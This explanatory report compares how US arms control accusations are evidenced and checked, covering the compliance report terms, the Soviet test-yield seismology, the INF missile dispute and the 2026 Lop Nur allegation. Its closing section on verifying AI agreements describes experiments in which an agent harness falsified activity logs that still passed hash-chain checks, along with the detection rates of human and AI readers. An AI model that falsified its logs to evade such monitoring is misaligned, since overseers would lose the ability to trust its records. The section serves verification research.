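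## US State Department compliance reports

Every year, the US State Department is supposed to report on whether other countries have kept their arms control agreements. No international body votes on the department's findings, unlike the IAEA's findings on Iran, which its Board voted on. The United States gathers the evidence, interprets the treaty, reaches the verdict and chooses its own response.

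A US finding does not bind any other state, but Washington can act on it without a tribunal's ruling. It did so in 2023, after finding that Russia was breaking New START, a treaty limiting both countries' long-range nuclear weapons. The United States stopped sending Russia data and notifications and revoked Russian inspectors' visas. The US State Department's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2025) defends these steps as lawful countermeasures that were proportionate, reversible, and known to Russia in advance.

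### Who drafts the report and who must agree

Congress requires the report under 22 U.S.C. 2593a, the US Code's *Annual Report to Congress* section. The President must send it to six congressional committees by 15 April each year. Under the statute, officials have different degrees of influence:

- The Secretary of State prepares the report.
- The Director of National Intelligence, who heads the US intelligence agencies, must concur.
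- The Secretaries of Defense and Energy and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must be consulted, but their agreement is not required.

Until 1999, the head of a separate Arms Control and Disarmament Agency wrote the report and only had to consult the intelligence chief. The present rule gives the intelligence agencies more power to stop a claim that their evidence does not support, but it may not always work. According to *State Dept Misses Congressional Deadline to Explain Iran Report Discrepancies*, an article on the partisan site Antiwar.com, intelligence officials called the Iran section of one edition "skewed" and complained that it ignored their assessments. If they were right, either their director concurred despite their objections or the department bypassed the check.

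The concurrence rule also applies only to the report. Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary responsible for arms control, accused China of secret nuclear testing in a February 2026 speech, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*.

For each agreement in dispute, the report must describe the issue and the efforts to resolve it, assess any damage to US security, and recommend what to do. Each year's report must include any issue raised since 1995 until it is resolved and the committees have received a detailed account of how. The report must be unclassified but can have classified annexes, which must summarize the intelligence on possible breaches in detail if the public text does not.

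The statute gives the accused state no right to see a draft, answer the charges or appeal. The State Department says it considers any information the country provides and tries to settle concerns through diplomacy. In 2024, however, it held no talks with Russia or Iran about their compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention, although the report found Russia in violation and raised concerns about Iran. An accused government can reply in public afterwards, as China did the day after the 2020 report came out (Kimball, 2020, *U.S. Makes Noncompliance Charges*).

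The United States also assesses its own compliance in the report, and it found that it had met all its arms control obligations in 2024. When another country formally raises a concern that the department considers legitimate, US agencies review it themselves.

### Is there a 2026 edition?

The April 2025 report was still the most recent when The War Zone published *China Secretly Testing Nuclear Weapons And Covering Its Tracks, U.S. Alleges* after DiNanno's speech. The State Department does not appear to have released a 2026 edition since, so there are no newer public definitions to compare with those of 2025.

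If the President misses the April deadline, the Director of National Intelligence must send the committees a separate assessment by 15 June. The statute requires an unclassified text but does not expressly require anyone to publish it, so Congress may have received a report that the public has not seen.

There have been long gaps between editions before, including one of about two years after the June 2003 edition. According to the Arms Control Association, officials blamed that delay on efforts to make the report more robust and on more urgent work, such as that on Libya's promise to give up its weapons programmes.

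The office that drafts the report has also changed. The Bureau of Arms Control, Deterrence, and Stability led the work on the 2025 edition. DiNanno (2026) told the Senate in *Arms Control and Transforming International Security Functions at the State Department* that the department merged that bureau with the nonproliferation bureau in July 2025. The merger did not change the statute's rules on who must agree.

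### Violations, concerns and adherence

The 2025 report uses different terms for legal obligations and political promises, and for firm findings and doubtful ones.

| Term | Type of commitment | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Violation, or non-compliance | Legally binding | The United States has determined that the state acted, or failed to act, contrary to its obligations |
| Compliance concern | Legally binding | There is reason to believe that the state may not have complied, but factual or legal doubt prevents a determination |
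| Non-adherence | Political | The United States has found that the state did not keep its commitment |
| Adherence concern | Political | There is reason to believe that the state may not have kept its commitment, but doubt prevents a determination |

The definition of a violation does not include a standard of proof, so officials can disagree about how sure they must be, just as members of the OPCW's Council can. The standard for a compliance concern is clearer and closer to reasonable suspicion, because the State Department needs only "reason to believe" that a state "may not have complied". OPCW investigators in Syria used a similar phrase, "reasonable grounds to believe", but they needed grounds to believe that a party was involved in an attack, not only that it may have been.

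The term "compliance concern" does not distinguish between factual and legal doubt. Better intelligence might remove factual doubt, but when the doubt is legal, as in the Cold War dispute over whether drifting radioactive gas counted as "debris", governments need to agree on what the treaty means.

"Adherence" applies to promises that are not legally binding, such as a voluntary pause in nuclear testing or the Missile Technology Control Regime, an arrangement to restrict missile exports. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention have promised to exchange data on their biological work every year, but that promise is political, so a state that sends nothing is not in violation. The statute uses "adherence" for binding obligations too, so the distinction is the State Department's own, and the department could change it without asking Congress.

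The department does not use its terms consistently. In its 2025 report, it finds North Korea in violation of the Biological Weapons Convention but discusses the evidence under the headings "Conduct giving rise to compliance concerns" and "Analysis of compliance concerns". A reader who saw only those headings would think the case was still in doubt.

Burma's entry shows that the department can decline to find a violation without clearing the state. The department concluded that the evidence did not show that Burma had violated the NPT in 2024, but said it remained concerned about Burma's lack of openness about past nuclear work. That concern goes back at least to the 2011 report. Burma could presumably end it by explaining the work, so in practice Burma carries some of the burden of proof.

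### Judging the purpose of biological research

The Biological Weapons Convention bans germs and toxins only in types and quantities that have no peaceful or protective justification, so a verdict often depends on what the research is for.

The State Department defines a biological warfare programme as an effort, approved by a country's leaders, to acquire, develop, modify, produce or keep biological agents for use or potential use as weapons. It expects such a programme to include at least one of these:

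- work on biological agents, or on devices to spread them, for use as a weapon, from research to production and testing;
- facilities that produce such agents or devices, or are intended to;
- training, doctrine or plans for using the agents as weapons;
- actual or attempted use.

Research "for use as a weapon" is a poor indicator on its own, because applying it requires knowing the purpose of the research, which is the hardest thing to establish. Military plans are more revealing, since a vaccine programme does not need a plan for spreading anthrax over a city. But a state is likely to guard such plans closely, so they are often harder to obtain than other evidence.

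The 2025 report discusses four countries under the convention.

| Country | Finding | Main evidence in the public text |
|---|---|---|
| North Korea | Violation | Ability to produce and genetically engineer agents, probable ability to deliver them with sprayers or poison pens, and no data declaration since 1990 |
| Russia | Violation | Renovation of a former Soviet military virus centre, incomplete declarations, and no evidence that it dismantled key parts of the Soviet programme |
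| China | Concern | Military research on toxins, and a past weapons programme it has never declared |
| Iran | Concern | Research with possible weapons uses at military-linked institutions, and few data declarations |

The State Department firmly states that North Korea has a national biological weapons programme, but it gives little public evidence. Most of the published details concern what the country could make. Ordinary biotechnology also requires the ability to grow bacteria or edit genes, so having that ability does not show an intent to make weapons. Evidence of intent may be in the classified annexes, which the public cannot assess.

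Russia's entry draws more on history. Moscow acknowledged the Soviet programme in 1992, and the department believes that Russia absorbed it instead of dismantling it. Renovating a laboratory would prove little in a country without that past, but the work at Sergiyev Posad is more suspicious because Soviet scientists once developed viruses as weapons there and Russia has never declared the site in the data exchange.

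The department says it is difficult to separate some of Iran's permitted public health research, drug production and defensive work from prohibited activity. It thinks Iran could turn legitimate research into a weapons capability if its leaders gave the order, but does not know whether they have directed officials to keep that option open. This uncertainty may explain why the department lists Iran only as a concern, since its definition of a weapons programme requires leadership approval. The report also excludes findings that relate only to possible future breaches. But the department assesses that Iran has not abandoned its intention to do offensive research, so the label does not mean that it considers Iran probably innocent.

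The department makes two complaints about China. The first is that toxin research at military medical institutions has potential weapons uses. The second concerns China's duty to destroy a past weapons programme or convert it to peaceful purposes. The department says it lacks the information to determine whether China has done this, and it raises a concern partly because China has not shown that it did. China thus carries some of the burden of proof, as a state does when the IAEA reports that it is "not able to verify" where nuclear material went.

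China joined the convention in 1984, but the department assesses that China's weapons programme lasted until at least the late 1980s. If so, China was in breach for several years. The department still calls the matter a concern in its 2025 finding, perhaps because the finding addresses China's position in 2024, when the department could not establish what remained of the old programme.

The countries named in the public reports have varied. The edition covering 2002 and 2003 named China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Syria in its findings on the convention, according to the Arms Control Association. By 2018 the public text covered only Russia, and entries on other countries reappeared in 2019, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. Yet according to the 2025 report, the department has addressed Iran's compliance every year since 1993. If both accounts are right,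 the 2018 discussion of Iran must have been in a classified annex. A country's absence from the public text therefore does not mean the United States has cleared it.

### Soviet nuclear tests and the 150-kiloton limit

Outsiders could more easily check the US accusation about Soviet nuclear testing in the 1980s, because scientists in many countries could record the same explosions. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 banned underground weapon tests above 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. It did not enter into force until 1990, but both governments had said they would observe the limit until then.

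In a January 1984 report to Congress on Soviet non-compliance, the Reagan administration called a number of Soviet tests a "likely violation" of the treaty but acknowledged that the evidence was ambiguous. The 2025 definitions have no such category, so an administration using them would have to describe such a case as a compliance concern or resolve its doubts before alleging a violation.

US analysts had no instruments at the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan, so they estimated yields from seismic waves recorded at distant stations. They measured the first waves to arrive, which travel through the Earth's interior, and converted their size into a magnitude. For explosions at a single site, magnitude *m* and yield *Y* in kilotons are related approximately by:

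*m* = *a* + *b* × log₁₀(*Y*)

The value of *b* is about 0.8, so a tenfold increase in yield adds about 0.8 to the magnitude. The value of *a* depends on site conditions, including how well the explosion transfers energy to the surrounding rock and how much the waves weaken on their way out. Analysts need explosions of known yield to measure *a*, and the United States had many of these in Nevada but none in Kazakhstan.

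The ground under Nevada absorbs more of the seismic waves' energy than the ground under the Soviet site, mostly because the upper mantle, the layer beneath the Earth's crust, is hotter under Nevada.

An analyst whose value of *a* is too low by *d* will overestimate the yield by a factor of 10 to the power *d*/*b*. If, for example, the Soviet site added 0.4 to the magnitude, a legal 150-kiloton test would look like one of about 474 kilotons on the Nevada formula. US analysts did correct for geology, and much of the dispute was about the size of the correction. If they removed only half the bias in this example, the same test would still look like one of about 267 kilotons.

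Random errors can also make legal tests look illegal. Suppose that 95% of estimates fall within a factor of two of the true yield, with errors equally likely in either direction. Forty tests at exactly the 150-kiloton limit would then produce about 20 estimates above it, including about one above 300 kilotons. Analysts can average out random errors by looking at many tests, but the geological bias pushes every estimate the same way, so ten high readings do not count as ten independent pieces of evidence.

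In the joint calibration explosions of 1988, scientists measured yields without relying on distant seismic stations. They ran a cable down a hole close to the bomb. The spreading shock wave crushed the cable, and they calculated the yield from how fast the cable shortened. The Soviet explosion produced a stronger distant signal than a Nevada explosion of the same yield would have, which supported the case for a large correction.

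With that correction, the seismic record was consistent with Soviet observance of the limit, but it could not prove that every test had stayed below 150 kilotons. On the formula above, tests of 150 and 160 kilotons differ by only about 0.02 in magnitude, far too little to settle a close case. In 1990 the two countries agreed on a protocol that allowed on-site measurement of large tests, and the treaty entered into force that year. The 2025 report repeats the department's earlier assessment that Russia has conducted nuclear weapons tests since 1996 without the notice the treaty requires, but it no longer disputes the size of the explosions.

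### Too little evidence, or too little clarity?

In *The State Department's Compliance Report Plays the Blame Game*, the Federation of American Scientists, a research group, criticised a report issued during the first Trump administration for offering "little evidence" and noted that the administration was leaving or questioning several arms control commitments at the same time. The timing gave readers a reason to ask whether the accusations served a policy the government had already chosen, though the accusations could still be accurate.

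In *Annual Compliance Report*, written for the conservative Heritage Foundation, Spring and Dodge (2012) had the opposite worry. They called that year's State Department report "an exercise in ambiguity" and wanted Congress to demand more thorough analysis and clearer advice on how to respond. Their complaint still applies to parts of the 2025 report. The statute calls for recommendations, but on North Korea's biological weapons the department promises only to keep monitoring and to consider whether talks are feasible.

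Publishing more evidence would help with both complaints. If Congress instead pressed officials for clearer verdicts, such as "violation" in place of "concern", while the evidence stayed secret, the report would be easier to act on but just as hard to check.

The argument for secrecy is that publishing evidence can expose the intelligence sources behind it. The same risk discourages requests for challenge inspections. The statute accounts for this problem by allowing classified annexes, and its rule on the intelligence director's separate report expressly mentions "intelligence sources and methods".

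These are good reasons to withhold evidence, but they do not make an accusation more likely to be true. Readers who cannot see the evidence have to treat the verdict itself as evidence, and its strength depends on how often the department accuses innocent countries. Suppose a reader initially thinks there is a 10% chance that a country has a weapons programme, and that the department detects 80% of real programmes. If it also wrongly accuses 20% of innocent countries, its accusation raises the probability to only about 31%. If it wrongly accuses 2%, the probability rises to about 82%.

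The department's past accuracy is hard to measure, and the 1984 report gives mixed evidence. It accused the Soviet Union of keeping a biological weapons programme and of building an illegal radar at Krasnoyarsk, and Moscow later admitted both. Its charge about nuclear tests looked much weaker after the calibration. It also accused the Soviet Union of involvement in toxin attacks in Southeast Asia, but scientists later found that the yellow spots cited as evidence were bee droppings.

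Members of Congress can question officials about the classified annexes, which provides some check despite the secrecy. But Congress is the accusing state's own legislature, and the accused government cannot see or challenge the evidence.

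## A Russian missile and an event at Lop Nur: two US accusations compared

In 2014 the United States accused Russia of building a banned cruise missile, and by the end of 2018 all its NATO allies had endorsed the charge. In February 2026 the United States accused China of carrying out a secret nuclear test in 2020. Eight months later nobody had independently confirmed that charge, according to the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026). In both cases Washington asked other governments to accept a conclusion that the public evidence could not establish.

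### The missile Washington would not name

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 barred the United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, from having ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. It covered cruise missiles, which fly under engine power like pilotless aircraft. In July 2014 the State Department's compliance report found that Russia had violated the treaty with a new cruise missile, a firmer verdict than a "compliance concern".

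The public report did not name the missile, describe the tests or explain how Washington knew about them. Russia called the charge baseless and said it could not tell which missile the Americans meant. US officials replied that they had privately given Moscow enough information to identify the missile, but would not publish details that might expose their sources. For more than three years, the public knew little more than the verdict.

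A White House official gave the missile's Russian designation, 9M729, in late 2017. On 30 November 2018 Dan Coats, then Director of National Intelligence, said Russia had first flight-tested the missile from a fixed launcher to distances well over 500 kilometres, and had then flight-tested it from a mobile launcher to distances below 500 kilometres.

Each kind of test could be legal on its own. The treaty let the parties test a sea- or air-launched missile from a fixed launcher on land, provided they used that launcher only for testing. A ground-launched missile with a range below 500 kilometres fell outside the ban. But if Russia had used the same missile in both series, it had a weapon that could fly a banned distance from a mobile launcher. The case therefore depended on whether both series used the same missile. Outsiders could now follow the reasoning, but they could not check this premise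 because Coats did not publish the evidence for it.

### Why a display could not settle the range

Russia acknowledged that the 9M729 existed but put its maximum range at 480 kilometres. At an event near Moscow on 23 January 2019, it showed foreign military attachés and journalists a launcher and the missile's launch tube. Russian officers described the missile as an upgrade of a legal one, with a heavier warhead that slightly shortened its range. The United States and several large allies did not attend.

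A launch tube limits how long and wide a missile can be, but range also depends on how much fuel the missile carries, how fast the engine burns it and how heavy the warhead is. The treaty defined a cruise missile's range as the distance it could cover before running out of fuel, and nobody can measure that by looking at a closed tube.

Even a live demonstration would have proved little, because a missile that can fly 2,000 kilometres can also come down after 480. A test flight proves only that a missile can go at least that far. Inspectors might have learned more by measuring the fuel tanks and engines of missiles picked at random from Russian units, but the treaty's inspections had ended in 2001, and Russia chose what to exhibit.

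### How NATO reached its conclusion

NATO's public wording became firmer over a year. In December 2017 the allies said the 9M729 missile raised "serious concerns". In July 2018 they said that, without a credible answer from Russia, a violation was the "most plausible assessment". This wording put some of the burden of proof on Russia. In December 2018 they stated without qualification that the missile violated the treaty.

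The United States had shared classified information with its allies, and at least one ally had intelligence of its own. The Dutch government told its parliament in November 2018 that Dutch intelligence confirmed the missile's development. Such confirmation is stronger evidence than a statement of support, because allies also had political reasons to agree with the United States. President Trump had announced in October that the United States would leave the treaty, and a public split among the allies would have helped Russia.

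No international body voted on the finding. The treaty had a commission in which the parties could discuss disputes, but neither side could outvote the other. Either could withdraw on six months' notice. The United States gave notice in February 2019, and the treaty ended on 2 August. In February 2026, DiNanno (2026) said in *Statement by U.S. Under Secretary of State for Arms Control* that US missiles of the formerly banned range were close to deployment.

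More evidence appeared after the treaty had ended. In October 2025 Reuters reported Ukrainian claims that Russia had fired 9M729s at Ukraine and that one had flown more than 1,200 kilometres. If the range claim is true, the 480-kilometre figure is false for the missiles Russia now uses, though Russia could have modified them after 2019.

### A faint signal from western China

In the same speech, on 6 February 2026, DiNanno said that China had conducted a "yield producing nuclear test" on 22 June 2020 and had used a method called decoupling to hide it from seismic monitors. He also said that China had prepared tests with yields in the hundreds of tons. He gave no supporting data. Hansler and Atwood, in *US accuses China of secret nuclear test*, quote a former senior US official who said that the government had declassified the information.

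According to the Arms Control Association, this was the first time the United States had directly accused China of breaking its obligations as a signatory of the test-ban treaty. In 2019 the State Department said China "probably" carried out weapon-related tests or experiments, but did not conclude that this was a violation.

Assistant Secretary of State Christopher Yeaw gave details on 17 February, in Hudson Institute's *Assistant Secretary of State Christopher Yeaw on the End of the New* (2026). He said a monitoring station at Makanchi in Kazakhstan recorded a magnitude 2.75 event near Lop Nur, China's nuclear test site, at 9:18 GMT. The station is about 720 kilometres from the site. China's ten documented tests there between 1990 and 1996 had magnitudes of 4.9 to 6.5, according to the Redwood Coast Tsunami Work Group (2026). The weakest of these tests shook the ground roughly 140 times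 as strongly as the 2020 event.

Yeaw saw "very little possibility" that the event was anything but an explosion. He said it did not look like an earthquake or a mining blast, which usually involves many charges set off in quick succession. Six days later he told diplomats in Geneva that it was "a probable explosion", according to the Los Angeles Times article *U.S. sheds light on its allegation of Chinese nuclear test*. By 29 April he had dropped the qualification, asserting in *Statement by the United States to the NPT Review Conference* (Yeaw, 2026) that China had "conducted yield-producing nuclear tests".

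"Probable explosion" is also a weaker claim than "nuclear test". Seismic waves can help distinguish an explosion from an earthquake, but at this size they cannot show whether the explosive was nuclear or chemical. Yeaw nevertheless told his Hudson audience that a nuclear chain reaction was "pretty obvious from the seismic graphs". Radioactive particles or gases could provide direct evidence of a nuclear explosion, but *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* (Osugi, 2026) pointed out that nobody had announced finding any.

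China's foreign ministry called the accusation "completely groundless" and a pretext for new US tests. China's disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, did not directly address the charge when DiNanno made it, according to Japan Today, but he rejected it outright later in February.

### What the monitors could see

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) in Vienna runs the treaty's monitoring network. In a statement published on the day of DiNanno's speech, CTBTO head Robert Floyd said the network had not detected any event on 22 June 2020 "consistent with the characteristics of a nuclear weapon test explosion" (CTBTO, 2026). He said the network can detect nuclear tests down to about 500 tonnes of TNT, or 3% of the yield of the Hiroshima bomb.

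After Yeaw gave the time, the CTBTO said in a second statement that its network had picked up two very small events 12 seconds apart at 9:18 (CTBTO, 2026). Both were far below the 500-tonne level, and the data could not show with confidence what had caused them.

Floyd's two statements are compatible because detecting a tremor takes a much weaker signal than identifying its cause. The network recorded the events, but the signals were too weak to show what caused them. His first statement was therefore evidence against a test large enough to identify from the network's data, but it did not clear China, because it was almost no evidence about a smaller or well-hidden test.

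Decoupling, which means exploding a bomb in a large underground cavity, makes this limit more serious. A bomb packed tightly into rock crushes the rock around it and sends out strong seismic waves. In a cavity, the hot gas expands before it reaches the walls, so it pushes on them less violently and the waves are weaker.

Osugi reports that NORSAR, a Norwegian institute that monitors nuclear tests, put the size of the events at 3 to 15 tonnes. If that figure assumes no cavity, the table shows what the true yield would have been if there was a cavity. The factors for hard rock and salt come from a 2012 National Academies of Sciences study cited by the Arms Control Association. The factor for tunnels comes from Kitov (2026), *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, and is based on chemical explosions.

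| Where the explosion took place | Reduction in apparent yield | True yield |
|---|---|---|
| Packed tightly in rock | None | 3–15 tonnes |
| Long, tunnel-shaped cavity | 5 to 10 times | 15–150 tonnes |
| Large cavity in hard rock | 20 to 40 times | 60–600 tonnes |
| Salt dome, the best result on record | 70 times | 210–1,050 tonnes |

The US accusation and Floyd's statements can therefore all be true. A 300-tonne nuclear test in a hard-rock cavity that reduced the signal thirtyfold would produce about the same signal as 10 tonnes of ordinary explosive in a quarry, which is one-fiftieth of the network's limit. Yeaw acknowledged that he could not work out the yield from the magnitude, because he did not know how much a cavity had weakened the signal.

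Experts disagree about how well the site suits decoupling. Rodgers and Bermudez, in *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, think it is suitable because it is built into a salt lake. The Arms Control Association notes that China's known tests there took place in granite and other rock, and a salt lake on the surface does not mean there is a thick salt dome below. The hard-rock figures therefore seem more relevant. Hard rock also cracks, so radioactive gas may leak out.

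### Independent checks

NORSAR found that the signal had strong compressional waves, which push and pull the ground in the direction they travel, and weaker shear waves, which move it from side to side. Explosions often produce this pattern because they push outwards in every direction. But small earthquakes can show the same pattern, especially when only one good station has recorded them. NORSAR could neither confirm nor refute the US charge. Its head of seismology, Ben Dando, said he saw no "really strong conclusive evidence", according to NPR's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026).

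The location is also uncertain. The CTBTO's two estimated positions are about 59 kilometres apart, and Osugi puts them more than 100 kilometres from the test site. If accurate, these positions would count against Yeaw's account of "a singular explosion" close to the site. But NORSAR cautioned that the data could not pinpoint the location, so this discrepancy does not clear China either.

Kitov searched the monitoring network's records for 21 to 23 June 2020 using waveform cross-correlation, a method for finding faint signals that resemble those of known earlier events nearby. He estimates that it can lower the detection threshold about tenfold. He found 30 candidate events in the region, 12 of them on 22 June. Most occurred during the working day, which suggested that they came from mining and other industry. No analyst had reviewed the computer-generated list, and Kitov did not yet know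 that the US accusation concerned an event at 9:18. His results cannot identify that event, but they suggest that small tremors were common enough to make an innocent explanation plausible.

Rodgers and Bermudez compared satellite images of Lop Nur's northern tunnel area from 26 March and 25 June 2020 and saw no significant change. According to Kitov's figures, hiding a one-kiloton test would require removing roughly 33,500 cubic metres of rock to make a cavity about 20 metres in radius. A smaller test would need less digging, and workers could have finished before March or dug elsewhere on the large site. The two analysts called their results inconclusive.

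On 30 September 2026 the United States set off chemical explosives underground to learn more about detecting low-yield nuclear blasts (The Straits Times, *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear*, 2026). *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) links the experiment to the allegations against China. The results may help analysts reinterpret the 2020 signal, but the dispute over Soviet tests in the 1980s shows the risk of assuming that seismic waves behave the same way in different rock.

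### No inspection without a treaty in force

The test-ban treaty provides for on-site inspections and a formal procedure for asking another state to explain an event, but states can use neither until the treaty enters into force. All 44 states listed in the treaty must ratify it first, and nine have not, including the United States and China.

Even with the treaty in force, an inspection would need the approval of at least 30 of the 51 members of its Executive Council. Inspections are easier to start under the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose own council votes only on whether to stop one. A single inspection under the test ban treaty could cover up to 1,000 square kilometres, with no two points more than 50 kilometres apart, so it could not include both of the CTBTO's estimated positions.

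One useful sign of an underground nuclear explosion is argon-37, a radioactive gas with a half-life of 35 days. The United States made its accusation almost six years after the event, and by then any argon-37 would have decayed to practically nothing. Inspectors could still look for a cavity or drill for longer-lived debris, but they would need a much better idea of where to drill.

Osugi suggests that China could avoid such suspicions by giving notice of chemical explosions above 300 tonnes, a voluntary measure in the treaty. That would not have helped here if the event was an ordinary blast of 3 to 15 tonnes. Seismic stations closer to Lop Nur would be more useful. Yeaw says China refused to allow them at distances comparable to those the United States accepts around its Nevada site. That refusal makes outside checking harder, but a government may also refuse in order to protect legal military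 work.

### What outsiders could verify

The United States published checkable data much sooner in the Chinese case than in the Russian one. Seismologists had a time, a station and a magnitude within 11 days of the accusation against China, while the public waited more than three years to learn even the name of the Russian missile, the 9M729. The Chinese accusation still won less support, because the seismic data fit an earthquake or an ordinary explosion as well as a nuclear test.

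The Russian missile was also easier for others to investigate. Governments could track its launchers and tests for years, and allies could compare US intelligence with their own. The event near Lop Nur lasted seconds and left one weak record. By late February 2026, US officials had met repeatedly with partners, including Britain and France, but it is not publicly known what intelligence they shared. When DiNanno spoke in Geneva, Britain said it shared US concerns about the growth of China's arsenal, but that statement did not endorse the testing charge.

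More disclosure about how the US arrived at the time of 9:18 could make a large difference. Kitov's 12 candidates are spread over the 1,440 minutes of 22 June, so a randomly chosen minute would have less than a 1% chance of containing one. If an intercepted message had pointed to 9:18 before anyone checked the seismic record, the match would be strong evidence that something had happened as described. If analysts instead started from a suspicious signal in the seismic record, the timing adds no evidence. When reporters asked whether the conclusion rested on other intelligence, Yeaw only repeated the seismic details.

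The possible errors also have different consequences. If Russia's missile was legal, the United States gave up a treaty that had kept a class of weapons out of Europe. If Washington had ignored a real violation, Russia would have gained missiles able to reach European capitals while the United States remained bound by the treaty. The allies most exposed to that threat had good reason to accept less than certain proof, but they also had much to lose if the treaty collapsed.

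Missing a Chinese test could do harm too. According to the 2012 study, a country could use secret tests below 100 tons to check weapon safety and develop simple low-yield designs, and larger ones to improve its warheads. But a false accusation could help justify new US explosive tests, and other countries would probably follow. Rodgers and Bermudez argue that the United States, with more than 1,000 past tests, would gain less from a return to testing than its adversaries.

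Trump had ordered testing "on an equal basis" in October 2025, more than three months before DiNanno accused China. His energy secretary later said the tests would not include nuclear explosions. The public evidence is strong enough to justify pressing China for seismic stations closer to Lop Nur or a site visit, which would do little harm if the accusation proved false, but too weak to justify resuming explosive nuclear tests.

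## What a signed AI activity log can and cannot prove

No agreement yet restricts automated AI research, and most of the monitoring systems one would need exist only as designs. In *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), Harack, Trager and colleagues judged that states could not yet verify rules on data-centre computing, but could after five years of serious work. Several of the proposed monitoring systems include signed activity logs.

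### What the log would record

Some proposals would log computing jobs. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper that had not gone through formal peer review, describes one such scheme. When a data centre's operator loads a job, it declares whether the job trains or runs an AI model, what code it uses, and where in memory the model and data sit. The chips then sign a certificate that ties the result to that code and data. Such a certificate is an attestation, a signed statement by hardware about which software or workload it was running.

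Other proposals call for logs of what AI agents do. The program that runs an agent, known as a harness, passes messages between the AI model and its tools and records what happens. A sample entry in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) lists the agent's version, the person it was working for, the tool it used, the details of the action (such as an email's recipient), the permission it relied on, and the time.

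An agreement on automated AI research would probably need both job logs and agent logs. A job log might show that a model ran on 2,000 chips for a week, but not whether it was answering customers or designing experiments. An agent log could show the experiments, but only if the harness recorded them.

The EU's AI Act requires automatic logging for high-risk systems but does not specify what the log of an agent's session should contain, according to *Agentic process evidence* (2026). The Act generally requires providers to keep logs for at least six months, far less than the almost six years between the event near Lop Nur and the US accusation. Baker and colleagues estimate that storing usage data for a month adds only around 0.01% to the cost of processing it with a large model. The bigger obstacle to keeping the data is that it may include medical records or state secrets, which their owners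 want deleted quickly.

### Hashes, signatures and keys

A hash is a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from data, and changing a single character of the data changes the fingerprint. In a hash chain, each log entry includes the hash of the entry before it. If an operator later altered entry 500, its hash would no longer match the one stored in entry 501. Correcting entry 501 would create a mismatch in entry 502, and so on to the end of the log.

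An operator that holds the signing key could still rebuild the chain from entry 500 onward and sign it again. Regularly sending the latest hash to an outside party would make such a change detectable. Once the outside party has the hash for 1 March, the operator cannot produce a different history of February that matches it. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) proposes using a blockchain, a shared ledger that many computers maintain, for this purpose.

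The company that runs an AI agent usually controls the key that signs the agent's log. In Baker and colleagues' chip-based scheme, each chip would instead hold its own secret key, which the chip's owner could not read or replace without leaving traces. The chip would also run only approved system software. The manufacturer usually approves that software today, but states might be able to transfer this power to an inspecting body. The security features of commercial chips have a mixed record, so inspectors could not yet rely on them against a determined government.

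A newer design tries to avoid any processor that both sides must trust. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes monitoring every cable between a data centre and the outside world. A device would hash all the traffic and send the inspecting party only the hashes, while the monitored state kept the data. Optical splitters, which copy the light in a fibre, would let each side check the other's equipment. The inspecting party could later pick any hash and require the state to send the matching data to a secure facility for checking. The researchers have not yet tested the full design, but they expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

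This arrangement would depend on the monitored state to hand over the data, just as the IAEA depended on Iran to release its camera recordings. If the state deleted or withheld the data, inspectors would know that something had passed through the cable but not what it was. An agreement could make deleting or withholding the data a breach in itself, much as the ICJ found Myanmar at fault for not preserving evidence.

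### Six claims behind one accusation

A body that relied on a log to find a state in breach would be accepting six separate claims. Signing the log secures only one of them, that nobody has altered the record.

| Claim | What supports it | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The record is unaltered | Signatures, a hash chain, and hashes held by an outside party | The operator may have written false entries at the start |
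| It was true when made | A second record that the operator does not control, and re-running a sample of jobs | A few false entries may escape the sample |
| It is complete | Counters in chips, accounts of total computing time, chip tracking and inspections | Work may have taken place on hidden chips |
| It describes this activity | Certificates that tie a model to its code and data | Several people or agents may share an account |
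| The activity served a prohibited purpose | The content of the work, tests of the resulting model, plans and witnesses | The same work may have a permitted use |
| The state is responsible | Orders, ownership and reporting duties | A company may have acted alone |

### False entries with valid signatures

A signature commits the signer to a record's accuracy but "does not prove the action happened", as *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) explains.

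In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) made a coding agent's harness write false records in 28 runs. In 14 runs it left out the AI model's reply, and in the other 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The hash chain verified in all 28, because the harness falsified the records before it calculated the hashes. The researchers also examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it.

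Records can also be wrong by accident. When the researchers ran SWE-agent, a widely used harness, exactly as released, it left tool calls out of the record in 19 of 28 runs. An inspector who found such a gap in a state's logs could easily mistake a software fault for concealment.

Reading the log carefully helped only a little. When Dai and colleagues altered records in one place, the best AI reader flagged 49% of the altered copies and 5% of the genuine ones. A flag was therefore about ten times as likely for an altered record as for a genuine one, a likelihood ratio of about 10. Panels of three human readers, deciding by majority, flagged 37% of the altered copies and 10% of the genuine ones, a ratio of less than 4.

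A second record worked much better. The researchers kept a separate ledger of what passed between the harness and the model, and compared it with the harness's own account. In one set of tests, with rules fixed in advance, this comparison caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records. Even if the true false-alarm rate were 3.5%, roughly the highest rate compatible with those 84 results at 95% confidence, the likelihood ratio would be about 28. But the researchers controlled the second ledger, and an accused government that controlled both records could make them agree.

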